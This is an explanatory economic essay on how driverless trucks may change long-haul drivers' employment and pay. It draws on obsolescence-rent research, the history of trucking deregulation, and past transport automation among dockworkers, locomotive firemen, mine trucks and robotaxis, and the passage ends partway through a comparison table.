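Suppose driverless trucks take over 75% of long-haul drivers' work, the share that would eliminate about 338,000 jobs if freight didn't grow. If the price of freight falls by 25% and the elasticity of demand is 1, freight grows by a third and human hours fall to 33% of their old level. With an elasticity of 2, they fall to 44%. For human hours to stay the same, freight would have to quadruple, which would require an elasticity of 4.8.

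A 25% fall is at the optimistic end of the range. *Going driverless would drop trucking insurance 40%, give $9 billion back* (Cannon, 2026) reports that the consultancy Steer Group expects driverless trucks to cut operating costs per mile by 15% to 25%. Aurora released that study, so this is an industry estimate. The next table also includes the 4% saving from the 1,000-mile lane with handovers at transfer hubs, and an extreme case in which the haulier saves the driver's full cost of $1.00 a mile and pays nothing for the driving system. The table assumes that hauliers pass on all their savings to customers.

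| Fall in the price of freight | Elasticity needed if trucks take 75% of the work | Elasticity needed if they take 47% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (lane with handovers) | 34 | 16 |
| 15% (industry estimate, low) | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| 25% (industry estimate, high) | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 44% (free driving system) | 2.4 | 1.1 |

The last column applies if driving takes up only half of long-haul drivers' working time. Even then, freight has to respond very strongly unless the driving system costs almost nothing.

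Such a strong response is unlikely, because freight is a small part of the price of most goods. If haulage makes up 4% of a product's price (an invented but reasonable figure), cutting haulage costs by a quarter makes the product 1% cheaper. Customers won't buy four times as much of it. Some freight could also move from rail to trucks, which would create some local work. Companies might also ship goods from farther away, but this would mostly add motorway miles, which automated trucks would drive, rather than more loads for local drivers.

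Cochrane may still be right about the whole economy, since cheaper freight can create jobs in other industries. But his argument probably doesn't save long-haul drivers' hours, and the drivers who lose them would compete for local work. If 338,000 long-haul jobs disappeared and half of those drivers looked for other heavy-truck jobs, they would add about 10% to the 1.6 million drivers already there. A rough formula for the effect is

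**percentage fall in pay = percentage of extra drivers ÷ (d + l)**

where *d* measures how much more driving labour employers want when pay falls, and *l* how many drivers leave when it does. If a 1% pay cut changes each by 1%, the newcomers would lower local drivers' pay by about 5%.

By Autor and Thompson's estimates, expertise in local driving would have to rise by about 0.3 standard deviations to make up for this. That seems unlikely for people who already do local work. They would face more competition when machines took over motorway driving, but their tasks wouldn't change.

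### How deregulation cut drivers' pay

Long-haul pay once fell by much more than 5% without any automation. Until 1980, federal rules limited who could haul freight between states and what they could charge. The Motor Carrier Act of that year removed most of these limits. New carriers entered and prices fell.

American Compass, quoting a book by Viscelli, reports that long-haul drivers' compensation per mile, including benefits, fell by 44% between 1977 and 1987. Lower compensation accounted for more than 60% of the savings in the first years after deregulation. Michael Belzer, an economist who was driving trucks at the time, said his pay fell by about a third "overnight" in 1981. The Teamsters represented about 70% of American truckers before 1980 and now represent about 5%.

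If Autor and Thompson's estimates are taken at face value, expertise would have had to fall by more than three standard deviations to explain a 44% fall in pay. But truck driving took much the same skill in 1987 as in 1977. The old rules had kept out competitors and let carriers charge high prices, and a strong union had won drivers a share of the money. Drivers lost that extra pay when non-union carriers could enter the market freely.

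The essay argues for regulation, and deregulation may not account for all of the 44% fall. The decade included deep recessions, and unions were declining in other industries too. Pay per mile also falls more than yearly pay if drivers cover more miles. In Autor and Thompson's data, average inflation-adjusted hourly pay across all transport jobs was about the same in 2018 as in 1980, so the damage was probably concentrated in long-haul trucking. Still, competition and the loss of union power probably explain more than a small part of such a large fall.

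Being better at the job hasn't reliably protected drivers' pay. In 1997 the carrier J.B. Hunt raised starting wages by 35% and stopped hiring beginners. Turnover and crash rates halved, but the savings didn't cover the higher wages, and in 2002 the company cut starting pay back to near its old level. Even if local driving after automation takes skill, a carrier that pays generously for it may lose business to one that pays less.

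For this reason, who employs the drivers at transfer hubs could affect their pay as much as the difficulty of their work. Viscelli expected these drivers to be badly paid contractors, but a carrier with a union contract might move its long-haul drivers to local routes at agreed rates. Rules on who can become a truck driver can also raise pay, as the recent crackdown on licences for foreign drivers seems to have done.

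### Jobs at hubs and screens

Driverless trucks also create work for people who don't drive. Cannon reports Steer Group's estimate that the industry already supports 17,000 American jobs, and that 82% of its workers earn more than the national median wage. Studies like this often count jobs at suppliers and in the shops where workers spend their wages, so the industry probably employs fewer people directly.

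The pay figure doesn't show that these jobs pay more than trucking, because the median heavy truck driver already earns about 15% more an hour than the national median. Many of today's jobs are also in developing the technology, and an engineer's salary in 2026 is a poor guide to what a yard inspector will earn in 2035.

Steer Group expects 170,000 driverless trucks to be covering 33 billion miles a year by 2035. At 55 miles an hour, that is 600 million hours of driving, or full-time work for 300,000 people at 2,000 hours a year. Remote assistance would provide 30,000 jobs if one worker can look after ten trucks, and 6,000 if one can look after 50. Developers want each worker to look after as many trucks as possible to keep costs down, so better software would mean fewer of these jobs per truck.

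Hubs and warehouses would probably need more people than remote assistance would. If the average trip is 500 miles, 33 billion miles would mean 66 million trips a year. If inspecting, coupling and refuelling took an hour of someone's time at each end, they would take 132 million hours a year, or about 66,000 full-time jobs. Adding 6,000 to 30,000 remote workers would bring the total to between 72,000 and 96,000, less than a third of the driving jobs replaced. This estimate leaves out local driving, which would add more jobs if the trucks still needed hubs. It also assumes that all the work is new, although warehouse staff might do some of it alongside their present jobs.

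Most of the early hub jobs would be in Texas and other Sunbelt states, near the motorways where the trucks run. Steer Group expects Texas to have the most activity until 2030 and driverless trucks to operate across the continental United States by 2035. Hub workers would have to live near their hub, while long-haul drivers can live almost anywhere. Remote assistants can work anywhere with a reliable connection, so a company could put all of them in one office, hundreds of miles from most of the drivers they replaced.

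Aurora has promised $1 million for training and education partnerships, or about $3 for each of the 300,000 driving jobs. Retraining for a very different occupation is hard even with more money. In a January 2026 interview quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, Autor said that shifts between occupations usually happen from one generation to the next, because few people can start again mid-career.

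Moving to hub work would be easier for truckers than most job changes. They already know how to inspect a trailer and couple it to a tractor, so they would need little training. But other people could also learn these tasks quickly, which would tend to keep pay low.

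## Do drivers lose or gain while the threat is still ahead?

Driverless trucks could change drivers' pay years before they replace many drivers. A 25-year-old considering the trade may choose another job if they doubt it will still exist when they are 45. Hauliers still need drivers in the meantime, and if too few people apply, hauliers have to pay more. A threatened occupation can therefore pay better for a while than it did when it seemed safe.

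Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Obsolescence Rents*, call this extra pay an obsolescence rent. They built a model of when it should appear and who should receive it, and tested it on the drivers of horse-drawn wagons, which motor trucks replaced a century ago.

### Extra pay for a job that may disappear

In the model, a working life has two halves. Young workers choose an occupation and, in the simplest version, stay in it for both. They all have the same alternative job, but they differ in how much they dislike driving. A young worker becomes a driver if

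**(w − c) + δ × (E − c) > 0**

Here *w* is how much more driving pays now than the alternative, and *E* is how much more the worker expects it to pay in the second half. *c* is the extra pay that would just make up for the unpleasantness of driving, and *δ* is a number below 1 that gives later years less weight. If *c* is $8,000 a year, *δ* is 0.9 and driving pays $10,000 extra for life, the sum is $2,000 + $1,800, and the worker becomes a driver. If the worker instead expects the extra pay to fall to $5,000 in the second half, the sum is $2,000 − $2,700, and the worker chooses the alternative, even though driving still pays $10,000 extra now.

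The model has three stages. In the no-shock stage, everyone expects demand for drivers to last. In the next stage, which Cavounidis and colleagues call anticipatory dread, demand is still high, but everyone knows that it may collapse, with the same probability in every period. The third stage, the aftermath, begins when demand collapses.

When dread begins, *E* falls but employers need as many drivers as before. People who were only just willing to drive now choose other work, so employers bid up *w* until it makes up for the risk. Pay is therefore higher in the dread stage than in the no-shock stage. It is lowest in the aftermath, while the number of drivers falls at each step. Just after the collapse, pay drops below its new long-run level because drivers who chose the job earlier are stuck in it and there are too many of them for the remaining work. Pay partly recovers as they retire.

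A fuller version of the model lets some older workers change occupation. Their careers will end soon, so they consider only current pay, and the obsolescence rent attracts them. The theory can therefore be tested by checking whether older workers join the threatened occupation. Any declining occupation ages if nobody new joins, but ordinary decline gives a 55-year-old no reason to start. The fuller version also implies that there would be no rent if everyone could change jobs freely, since nobody could get stuck.

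To see how large the rent might be, suppose a driver could earn the same in another job, but would lose $15,000 a year for ten years if demand collapsed, or until retirement if that came sooner. These figures are invented. Ignoring interest, the pay that makes up for the risk is

**extra pay a year = yearly chance of collapse × loss if it comes**

| Yearly chance of collapse | New driver with a long career ahead | Driver who will retire after next year |
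|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,500 | $150 |
| 2% | $3,000 | $300 |
| 5% | $7,500 | $750 |

If the yearly chance of automation is 1%, a new driver needs less than 3% on top of the median heavy truck driver's pay of $58,600 to make up for the risk. Ordinary swings in the freight market could easily hide extra pay that small.

### From horses to motor trucks

American businesses could buy motor trucks by 1897 but had registered only about 10,000 by 1910. Over the next decade, teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, could see that trucks were coming but didn't know when. Electric trucks still competed with petrol ones, and many roads were too poor for either. Then the First World War led manufacturers to build thousands of trucks, and afterwards the army's surplus flooded the civilian market. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore date the dread stage from about 1910 and the shock to about 1919.

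| Year | Teamsters | Share of employed men | Registered motor trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 407,747 | 1.75% | |
| 1910 | 421,983 | 1.38% | about 10,000 |
| 1920 | 350,657 | 1.07% | just over 1 million |
| 1930 | 177,815 | 0.47% | about 3.5 million (in 1929) |

The number of teamsters fell by 17% in the 1910s and 49% in the 1920s, as the model predicts. Census officials, who classified jobs differently, recorded a fall of about 5% in the 1910s and 73% in the 1920s, so the early decline is less certain than the later one.

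The ages of the men who entered and left teamster work fit the theory best. By linking individual census records, Cavounidis and colleagues found that men aged 20 in 1910 were about 66% as likely to become teamsters by 1920 as men of that age had been in the previous decade. Teamsters of the same age were about 80% as likely to stay. The oldest workers were more likely both to become teamsters and to remain teamsters than in the previous decade. Age made much less difference in general labouring, the occupation that exchanged the most workers with teamster work.

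An earlier version of the study found similar ageing among dressmakers and hat makers before department stores took over their trade with ready-made clothes, according to NBER's *Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption* (2024).

The evidence on pay is weaker. In five large cities, teamsters' weekly union rates rose by 8.1% relative to rates in similar trades, such as house painting, between 1913–16 and 1919. They then fell by 19.8% in one year and recovered little in the 1920s. The fall is clear, but the rise is only marginally significant. The rise also came after America entered the war in 1917, although the threat from motor trucks had been visible since about 1910.

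Cavounidis and colleagues accept that fear of obsolescence can't explain all of the rise, but they argue against a wartime boom in haulage because rail tonnage was roughly flat from 1916 to 1920. However, teamsters mostly moved goods within cities, so rail tonnage measures their work only indirectly.

### Occupations that computers threatened

In a more recent test, Cavounidis and colleagues followed 301 large occupations from 2005 to 2019, comparing those that Frey and Osborne's risk scores rated certain to be automated with those rated completely safe. Employment in the threatened occupations grew 3.5% a year more slowly than in the safe ones, while weekly earnings grew 0.37% a year faster. Over 14 years, that adds up to 39% fewer jobs and 5% higher pay. The average age of workers in the threatened occupations also rose by almost a year more.

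Higher pay with fewer jobs suggests that workers were avoiding these occupations, because pay should have fallen if employers had simply needed fewer workers. To exclude occupations that computers had already hit, the researchers looked separately at 152 occupations that grew until 2013 and didn't shrink much afterwards. In these occupations, the pay gap was about 3% over the whole period. It shrank further and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for workers' age, education and other characteristics. The estimates for 2013 to 2019 alone are larger and remain significant after those adjustments.

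The later figures have another plausible explanation. Most of the jobs that Frey and Osborne rated as risky were badly paid, and in the late 2010s low unemployment and higher minimum wages raised American pay fastest at the bottom. That could have produced the same pattern even if nobody was worried about computers. Even taken at face value, the estimates imply a small rent for truck drivers, whose score was 0.79, with a gain of about 2.5% to 4% over 14 years.

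### Are young people avoiding trucking?

Cavounidis and colleagues regard the ageing of the driver workforce as their firmest result about trucking. They compared 2015–18 with 2005–06, using as a benchmark six similar occupations that are safer from automation, including cooks and construction managers. Far fewer men aged 30 to 45 became truck drivers. More older men did, except those close to retirement, and drivers aged 46 to 56 became more likely to stay.

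Men under 30 should have been the most cautious, but they kept entering trucking at about the same rate relative to the other occupations. The researchers also found that the trends in truckers' pay and employment depended on who they counted as a trucker and which data they used. They say it is too early to conclude that trucking has entered the dread stage.

Young people may be avoiding trucking for other reasons. According to an opinion essay in The American Conservative, they are less likely to sign on because the work pays less and less. We can check this by comparing trucking pay with pay in other jobs. It should have been falling in relative terms if the essay is right, whereas fear of obsolescence should push it up.

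*End of the Road* (Salman, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that automation itself puts people off truck driving. New York State had no driverless taxis, but people in some neighbourhoods had many Facebook friends in Phoenix and San Francisco, where Waymo was operating them. As Waymo's service grew, heavy-truck licences fell as a share of new licences in those neighbourhoods, compared with others in the same county. One standard deviation more exposure through friends reduced the share by 0.23 percentage points, or 9% of its average. Among drivers aged 42 or younger, the fall was 0.41 points. Salman found no such fall in licences for buses and smaller trucks, whose drivers mostly work locally, and no effect from having friends in similar places without driverless taxis.

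In a separate national survey, drivers in more exposed areas earned about 2.6% more. They also worked 12 minutes longer a week, but that is less than half a percent of their hours, so it explains little of the pay difference. This is probably the best evidence of an obsolescence rent in trucking today, but it is thin because the survey includes van drivers and the pay result reflects only Waymo's early years in Phoenix. Salman also extrapolates from New York to estimate that there would be about 180,000 fewer drivers nationally. That estimate depends on the rest of the country reacting as New York did, and on the number of working drivers falling by the same percentage as new licences.

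### The pay rises of 2026

Drivers' pay has climbed quickly in 2026. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Nussbaum, Roehl Announce Second Driver Pay Increase This Year* (2026) reports increases across the industry, and *Driver pay changes hit a four-year high* (Shaver, 2026) describes fleets competing for a shrinking pool of qualified drivers. But truckload volumes were flat through August and about 8.6% below their 2022 peak, *Why This Trucking Recovery Is Different* (Lockridge, 2026) reports. The trucking association's chief economist, Bob Costello, called the recovery "all supply driven."

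The model predicts fewer drivers and higher pay in the dread stage, with no increase in freight. But a government that takes drivers off the road would have the same effect, and the American government has been doing that.

Until recently about 200,000 people held non-domiciled commercial licences, which states issue to foreign nationals who are not permanent residents. A rule that took effect in March 2026, FMCSA's *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Drivers Licenses (CDL)* (2026), limits these licences to people with certain employment-based visas. FMCSA expects only about 6,000 to remain after a few years, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA issues new rule addressing non-domiciled CDLs*. In Public Citizen's *Petition for Review* (2026), opponents asked a federal appeals court to review the rule.

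The expected loss of 194,000 licences equals almost 9% of the 2.2 million drivers counted in *Trucking By the Numbers* (Wolfe, 2026), though some of these licence holders drive buses or don't drive for a living. Most of the loss is still to come because many of these licences last up to five years, Heavy Duty Trucking reports.

Other measures worked faster. By May 2026, more than 28,000 illegally issued licences had been revoked and the government had removed more than 6,800 training providers from its register, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026). Since June 2025, roadside inspectors have also been able to order drivers off the road for failing an English test.

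The 28,000 drivers whose licences were revoked are about 1.3% of all drivers. As a rough estimate, if a 1% pay rise makes hauliers want 1% fewer drivers and attracts 1% more, losing 1.3% of drivers raises pay by about 0.6%. Hauliers and drivers both respond less in the first months. If they respond only a quarter as strongly, pay rises by 2.5%. The English tests, the removal of training schools and the loss of hauliers that went out of business during four poor years for freight would all add to that.

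The timing also points to the crackdown. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Truck Driver Demand Drives Wages Up in 2021* (2022) puts the median truckload driver's earnings at about $69,700 in 2021, and Transport Topics' *Truck Driver Pay Weathers Weaker Freight Conditions* puts them at $76,420 in 2023. Pay thus rose 10% while consumer prices rose about 12%. It then lagged behind inflation in 2024 and 2025, according to Truckers News' *Driver pay doesn't keep up with inflation; benefits are a leading cost*.

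Drivers' real pay was therefore slipping in the years when driverless trucks came closest, including 2025, when Aurora launched its service. It rose only after the government began removing drivers. FleetOwner's *Driver pay is rising on fleet executives’ watch lists* (2026) reports that by June 2026 fleet managers were expecting higher wages because of enforcement. These figures may still hide a small obsolescence rent, since weak demand for freight could have cancelled it out before 2026. But the crackdown explains the recent jump much better.

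The fear of automation could also be partly self-fulfilling. Salman points out that when drivers stay away, hauliers have to pay those who remain more, and so have more reason to automate.

### Worried drivers who invest more

Some drivers respond to the threat by committing further to trucking. In the summer of 2019, surveyors approached 1,237 long-haul drivers at truck stops in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Texas, and 123 of them answered an online questionnaire. Shoag, Strain and Veuger (2021), in *How Do Workers Perceive the Risks from Automation*, report that 44% were very or somewhat worried about driverless vehicles. The most concerned drivers were the most likely to plan to invest further in trucking, by buying their own truck or gaining a licence endorsement to carry hazardous materials or other special loads.

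Shoag and colleagues explain this as an arms race. Two drivers might compete for one remaining job, worth 3 units to whoever gets it. If neither invests, each has an even chance and can expect 1.5. If only one spends 1 unit on an endorsement, that driver gets the job and is left with 2, while the other gets nothing. Both therefore invest, their chances are even again, and each can expect only 0.5, which is 1 unit less than if neither had invested.

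Mistaken beliefs about retraining seem to make this worse. Half the drivers thought one community college course would cost more than $600, but the average cost after grants is close to zero. Worried drivers who thought college was cheap were no more likely than others to seek endorsements. When drivers were asked what they would do if they had to leave trucking within a year, 22% mentioned going back to school and 32% said they would do nothing to prepare.

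Cheap college might not change many minds, however, because trucking pays so well compared with the alternatives. Shoag and colleagues put a 35-year-old's future earnings at $718,700 in trucking, $461,700 in other jobs for high school graduates, and $580,800 with some college education. An even chance of keeping a trucking job or having to take one of those other jobs is worth $590,200. After $5,000 for endorsements, that is $4,400 more than the college route, even if college is free. But the advantage disappears if the chance of keeping the job drops below 48%, or if trucking pay stops growing.

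The survey is too small to settle much. Only about 36 drivers counted as very concerned, and even fewer of them also thought college was cheap. It also missed everyone who had already left trucking, or never started, because of the threat. Another of its results fits the obsolescence-rent theory better. Drivers who expected trucking jobs to shrink rapidly were 41 percentage points less likely to say they would stay in the occupation.

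### Who keeps the extra pay?

Hauliers don't generally pay drivers less for being close to retirement. If the yearly chance of collapse is 5% and new drivers will only take the job for an extra $7,500, older drivers receive it too. A driver who will retire after next year would accept $750 for the risk, so the other $6,750 is a windfall.

If the collapse comes after five years, a driver who retires just before it has collected $37,500 in extra pay and lost nothing. Someone who joined a year before it has collected $7,500 and loses $150,000. A driver needs 20 years of extra pay to cover that loss. The extra pay is fair compensation on average, but the drivers who collect most of it may not be the ones who suffer the loss.

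New drivers may also ask for too little extra pay, because the people most willing to enter a threatened occupation are those who think the threat is remote. If they believe the yearly chance is 1%, they will accept an extra $1,500 a year, and if it is really 5%, they are underpaid by $6,000 a year. In 2026 the licence crackdown makes this more likely, because it raises pay for reasons unrelated to when driverless trucks will arrive.

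Young drivers have one advantage in that they can switch to other work more easily after a collapse. Of the teamsters who moved to other occupations in the 1920s, 13% of those aged 26 to 35 by the end of the decade became truck or tractor drivers, compared with 5% of those aged 56 to 65. The older men more often became labourers or farmers. An older trucker therefore gains from the threat only by retiring in time. Those who misjudge the timing may find it hardest to get comparable work.

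### Did office workers have enough warning?

An obsolescence rent takes time to build up, because people must learn of the threat before it arrives and enough of them must choose other work to make employers raise pay. Truck drivers have been hearing about driverless trucks for more than a decade, so the rent has had time to build up, even if little of it shows in their pay.

Clerks also had some warning, because their high risk scores were public by 2013. They may therefore have received part of the 3% to 5% that threatened occupations gained by 2019. That would have been worth at most about $2,300 a year to the average customer service representative.

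Most professionals had almost no warning. Lawyers' risk scores, for example, were very low. Someone who started university in 2016 and law school in 2020 graduated in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and had no reason to demand extra pay for the risk. If AI does sharply cut demand for such workers, they will have gone almost straight from the model's no-shock stage to its aftermath. That is worse than a collapse after a period of dread, which would have put some people off entering. Without that warning, more people are in the occupation when demand falls, so pay falls further.

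Long training also slows the adjustment. A trucking school can train a new driver within weeks, so the supply of drivers falls quickly after bad news. If every applicant had decided against law school in 2023, the students already enrolled would have kept graduating until about 2026.

People now choosing a career can take AI into account. Salman suggests that young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI may have fallen partly because they are avoiding office jobs. Starting pay would help test this, since it should rise if graduates are staying away and stagnate or fall if employers are hiring fewer of them.

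## What happened when other transport work was automated?

After horse-team drivers, other transport workers also lost work to machines. Dockworkers lost much of theirs to containers, locomotive firemen to diesel engines, and mine truck and ride-hailing drivers to driverless vehicles. Workers did best where a strong union could bargain for part of the savings or where the employer had other jobs to offer.

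### Dockworkers and the container

Before containers, gangs of longshoremen moved cargo in and out of a ship's hold piece by piece. Unloading a ship full of bagged sugar took 6,650 hours of work, according to the website Waterfront Action. After sugar began to be shipped loose in 1942, the job took 1,000 hours. Containers later cut the longshore work on a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850. Ports would have had to handle 13 times as many ships to keep the same number of men busy.

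The ILWU, the longshoremen's union on the American West Coast, had rules that limited the size of each load and set the number of men in a gang. In October 1960 it agreed to accept new machines and gave up many of these rules in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960). In return, employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for early retirement and for a guaranteed minimum income if machines reduced the work.

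The guarantee covered only fully registered members, known as A men. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*, B men, who ranked lower on the register, and casual workers would lose work first if it ran short. According to another copy of the entry, B men and casual workers did become unemployed.

The agreement was a good bargain for the A men. Labor Arts, a labour history site, describes dramatic increases in their wages and benefits. But in their introduction to an interview with a former union official in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, Carlsson and Stallone (1996) call the agreement a submission to faster work and say that it divided longshoremen into new ranks.

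The union also hadn't foreseen where the work would go. The historian Marc Levinson explains that checking cargo and planning loads moved to computers, while warehouses and repair shops moved miles inland, where other people could do the work for less. A strike closed the West Coast ports for 134 days in 1971 and 1972, and a central issue was who should fill and empty containers.

About 15,000 ILWU members returned to work after that strike. The contract that the union negotiated in 2022 and 2023 covered about 22,000 dockworkers, and employers said the average full-time member earned about $195,000 a year. Over half a century, growth in trade seems to have made up for the hours lost on each ship, partly because containers made shipping so cheap. Cheaper freight might also save truckers' jobs, but growth that slow would come too late for a trucker who is 50 now. The union has not stopped automation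 either. In a letter about a terminal in Los Angeles, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) pointed out that more recent contracts also allowed it.

### Firemen on engines without a fire

A steam locomotive needed an engineer to drive it and a fireman to keep up the fire and the boiler pressure. A diesel has no fire, but in 1937, when diesels were still rare, the firemen's union won an agreement to put firemen on many of them. *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads* cites a forecast in the union's journal that this would create about 700 jobs. By 1963, diesels had replaced nearly all steam engines, and about 33,000 firemen worked on diesel freight and yard trains.

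The union argued that firemen were still useful because they watched the left side of the track. The railways replied that the head brakeman, who also rode in the cab, could do that.

A presidential commission studied the question for thirteen months and decided that only passenger trains needed firemen (The Harvard Crimson, 1963). It proposed eliminating most of the other positions by attrition and paying benefits to junior men who would have to leave. The railways agreed to negotiate on those terms, but the unions refused and a national strike seemed likely. In August 1963 Congress sent the dispute to binding arbitration, which it had never before imposed in peacetime, according to Time.

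The arbitrators issued their award that November, as the National Mediation Board's *1964 Annual Report* (1964) recounts. The railways could eliminate 90% of firemen's jobs on freight and yard diesels, or about 30,000 jobs, but they had to rely on attrition to avoid hardship. Attrition can be slow. If a tenth of the remaining firemen left each year (an invented rate), it would take more than six years to halve their number and 22 years to cut it by 90%.

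Congress had asked the arbitrators only about firemen and the size of train crews, so the men who stayed kept the pay rates in their union contract. Many firemen became engineers, since working as a fireman was the usual training for driving a train. The main losers were young men whom the railways would otherwise have hired as firemen.

The award lasted only two years, but the parties were still in court over it in January 1970, when Corcoran (1970) ruled in *Bangor and Aroostook Railroad Company v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen* on how many men a train needed. They settled in 1972, 35 years after the first agreement. The union could hold out for so long partly because it represented more than 99% of firemen, according to the National Mediation Board's *PEB 164 Report*. It also dealt mostly with large railways, which employed about 93% of the industry's workers.

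Diesel locomotives did more immediate damage to jobs in the repair shops than in the cabs. Boilermakers lost much of their work, and blacksmiths and machinists lost some of theirs, while electricians gained work. Counting only the jobs lost in the cabs therefore misses part of the effect.

### Driverless trucks in Australian mines

Driverless trucks have hauled iron ore for years in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. They run on private roads, and staff monitor many of them from control rooms in Perth, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*, citing the research firm GlobalData, reported more than 2,000 such trucks worldwide, roughly four times as many as four years earlier.

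BHP told Australian Mining that switching its Newman East mine to driverless trucks would create 41 permanent jobs and cause no redundancies, and that many truck operators had already moved to new roles. But a truck that runs day and night needs about four drivers to cover the shifts, so the mine could have employed about 80 drivers for its 20 trucks.

Fortescue, another iron-ore company, said it had trained about 3,000 people to work with driverless trucks. Only a little over 200 of them trained as mine controllers or system specialists. Anyone who works near a driverless truck needs training, so the total doesn't show how many affected workers moved to new jobs. QMEB's *Driverless truck rollout complete at multiple metal mines* nevertheless took it to mean that thousands had.

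According to the OECD, Rio Tinto cut about 200 jobs when it automated the trucks at two of its 16 Pilbara mines, and expected to cut 500 across all 16, or about 4% of its workforce in the region. Many of the people who held these jobs probably moved to other work at the company. The trade publication Mining Magazine reported that mines usually redeployed most staff who already knew the site's procedures, because the mines were growing and short of labour, and that the net effect on jobs was negligible.

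Rio Tinto's driverless trains affected an older group of workers. In the Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*, a company manager said the aim was for nobody to lose a job. Some drivers left because their work was changing, and the company focused on keeping enough of them to shunt trains and recover broken-down ones.

There is little independent research on the drivers themselves. *From truck driver to systems engineer* (2023), a study from Curtin University in Perth, draws on interviews with 25 employees at a mine that was adopting driverless trucks, and notes that nobody had yet studied how front-line workers experienced the change. Interviews with employees also miss anyone who has left. There is also little good documentation of how pay changed for drivers who moved to control rooms.

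Moving workers into new jobs may be harder in future. The trade magazine Mine reports that at the Boddington gold mine, many former truck drivers and drill operators now supervise the machines from a control room. But it also cites a forecast by AUSMASA, the industry's skills body, that truck-driving jobs will fall by a double-digit percentage by 2028. According to the ABC's *Automation is growing in Australia's mining industry* (2026), unions worry about the effect on regional communities. A driver who takes a control-room job in Perth may keep a good wage, but the mining town loses the driver's spending, and perhaps the driver's family moves away too.

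### Robotaxis and ride-hailing drivers

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are the newest of these cases and the closest to driverless trucks in technology. By mid-2026 they took about 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to estimates by the research firm YipitData reported in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

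Uber and Lyft drivers are contractors, so they can lose much of their work without being laid off. Gridwise Analytics (2026), which collects data on drivers' earnings, found that drivers in five cities with robotaxis made 5.3% fewer trips per hour at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. In Los Angeles, the number fell by nearly 10%. But trips per hour also fell by 2.6% nationally, so something other than robotaxis probably caused about half of the decline in the five cities.

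The next table combines hourly pay from The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* with newer data on platform fees from Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. The fee rate is the share of the passenger's payment that Uber or Lyft keeps.

| Area | Hourly pay, July 2024 to July 2025 | Fee rate, second quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 |
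|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −46.3% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −12.9% |
| National comparison | +1.0% | +6.9% |

Pay fell in all three cities while it rose nationally, which suggests that robotaxis did some harm. But pay fell least in Phoenix, where robotaxis had the largest share of spending. The Rideshare Guy also blames an oversupply of human drivers, which lets the platforms offer smaller bonuses.

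Platform fees and driver earnings have since diverged between San Francisco and Los Angeles, although robotaxis have about the same share of spending in both. In San Francisco, the median platform fee dropped from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip, while the median passenger still paid $16.95. If the whole reduction went to drivers, they would get about 10% more per trip. Gridwise reports that drivers there earned 16% more per quarter than two years earlier, before adjusting for inflation. Fees barely changed in Los Angeles. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reported in October that drivers there have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived.

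Uber and Lyft may have taken a smaller cut in San Francisco to compete with Waymo, which would have benefited drivers there. Gridwise warns that its data can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets. Part of the 16% could also come from people who drove only a few hours a week giving up, which would raise average earnings among the remaining drivers even if nobody earned more.

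Some Waymo rides may not replace Uber rides. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compared established Uber customers in the same three areas. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, those who took up Waymo cut their Uber trips by nearly the same percentage as those who never used it. That suggests most of their Waymo rides were extra. But the sample included only 268 Waymo users, all unusually heavy early users, who might have taken more Uber rides without Waymo.

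The technology company Baidu runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go in Wuhan, China. Yu et al. estimated from more than 200,000 daily income records that the service's arrival reduced taxi drivers' average daily income by 10.9%. They used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in income for drivers exposed to the service with the change for those who weren't. In a survey, drivers also reported longer hours and more stress. If they did work longer, their hourly income fell by more than 10.9%.

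That effect is surprisingly large for such a small service. According to China Policy, Apollo Go had about 3,900 orders a day in Wuhan in 2024, and forecasts for the end of that year put it at 16,800, or 4.3% of the city's ride-hailing orders. Even if human drivers would otherwise have served all of those orders, the average driver would have lost only about 4% of orders. Robotaxis could have hurt drivers more in the districts where the service was concentrated, or by forcing down fares.

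Competition from new human drivers may also explain some of the loss. China added 1.48 million registered ride-hailing drivers in 2023, an increase of 29%. Reuters interviewed a Wuhan builder who had turned to driving as construction slowed. If these new drivers were concentrated in the areas with robotaxis, the estimated effect of robotaxis would include some of the loss that the new drivers caused.

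Landymore (2026), in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*, describes former Lyft drivers in the United States who now clean and service Waymo's robotaxis. Waymo's co-chief executive told Fortune (2026) that the shift to driverless cars would create new jobs, but the company had only about 3,000 cars at the time, and one cleaner can look after many of them.

*Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (Axios, 2026) reports that a drivers' group wants the city to charge 50 cents to $1 for each robotaxi ride and spend the money on retraining. The group's evidence consists of drivers' stories and screenshots of their earnings, according to *Таксуете на своей машине в надежде заработать?* (Antipov, 2026). Uber says it is already recruiting fewer new drivers in Atlanta, and Waymo has proposed a $20 million fund to support workers. The drivers are asking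 for something like the dockworkers' fund of 1960, but they lack the bargaining power that dockworkers had from being able to close a port.

### Which of these resembles trucking?

| Workers | Union | Pace of change | Employers | Who owns the vehicles or machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
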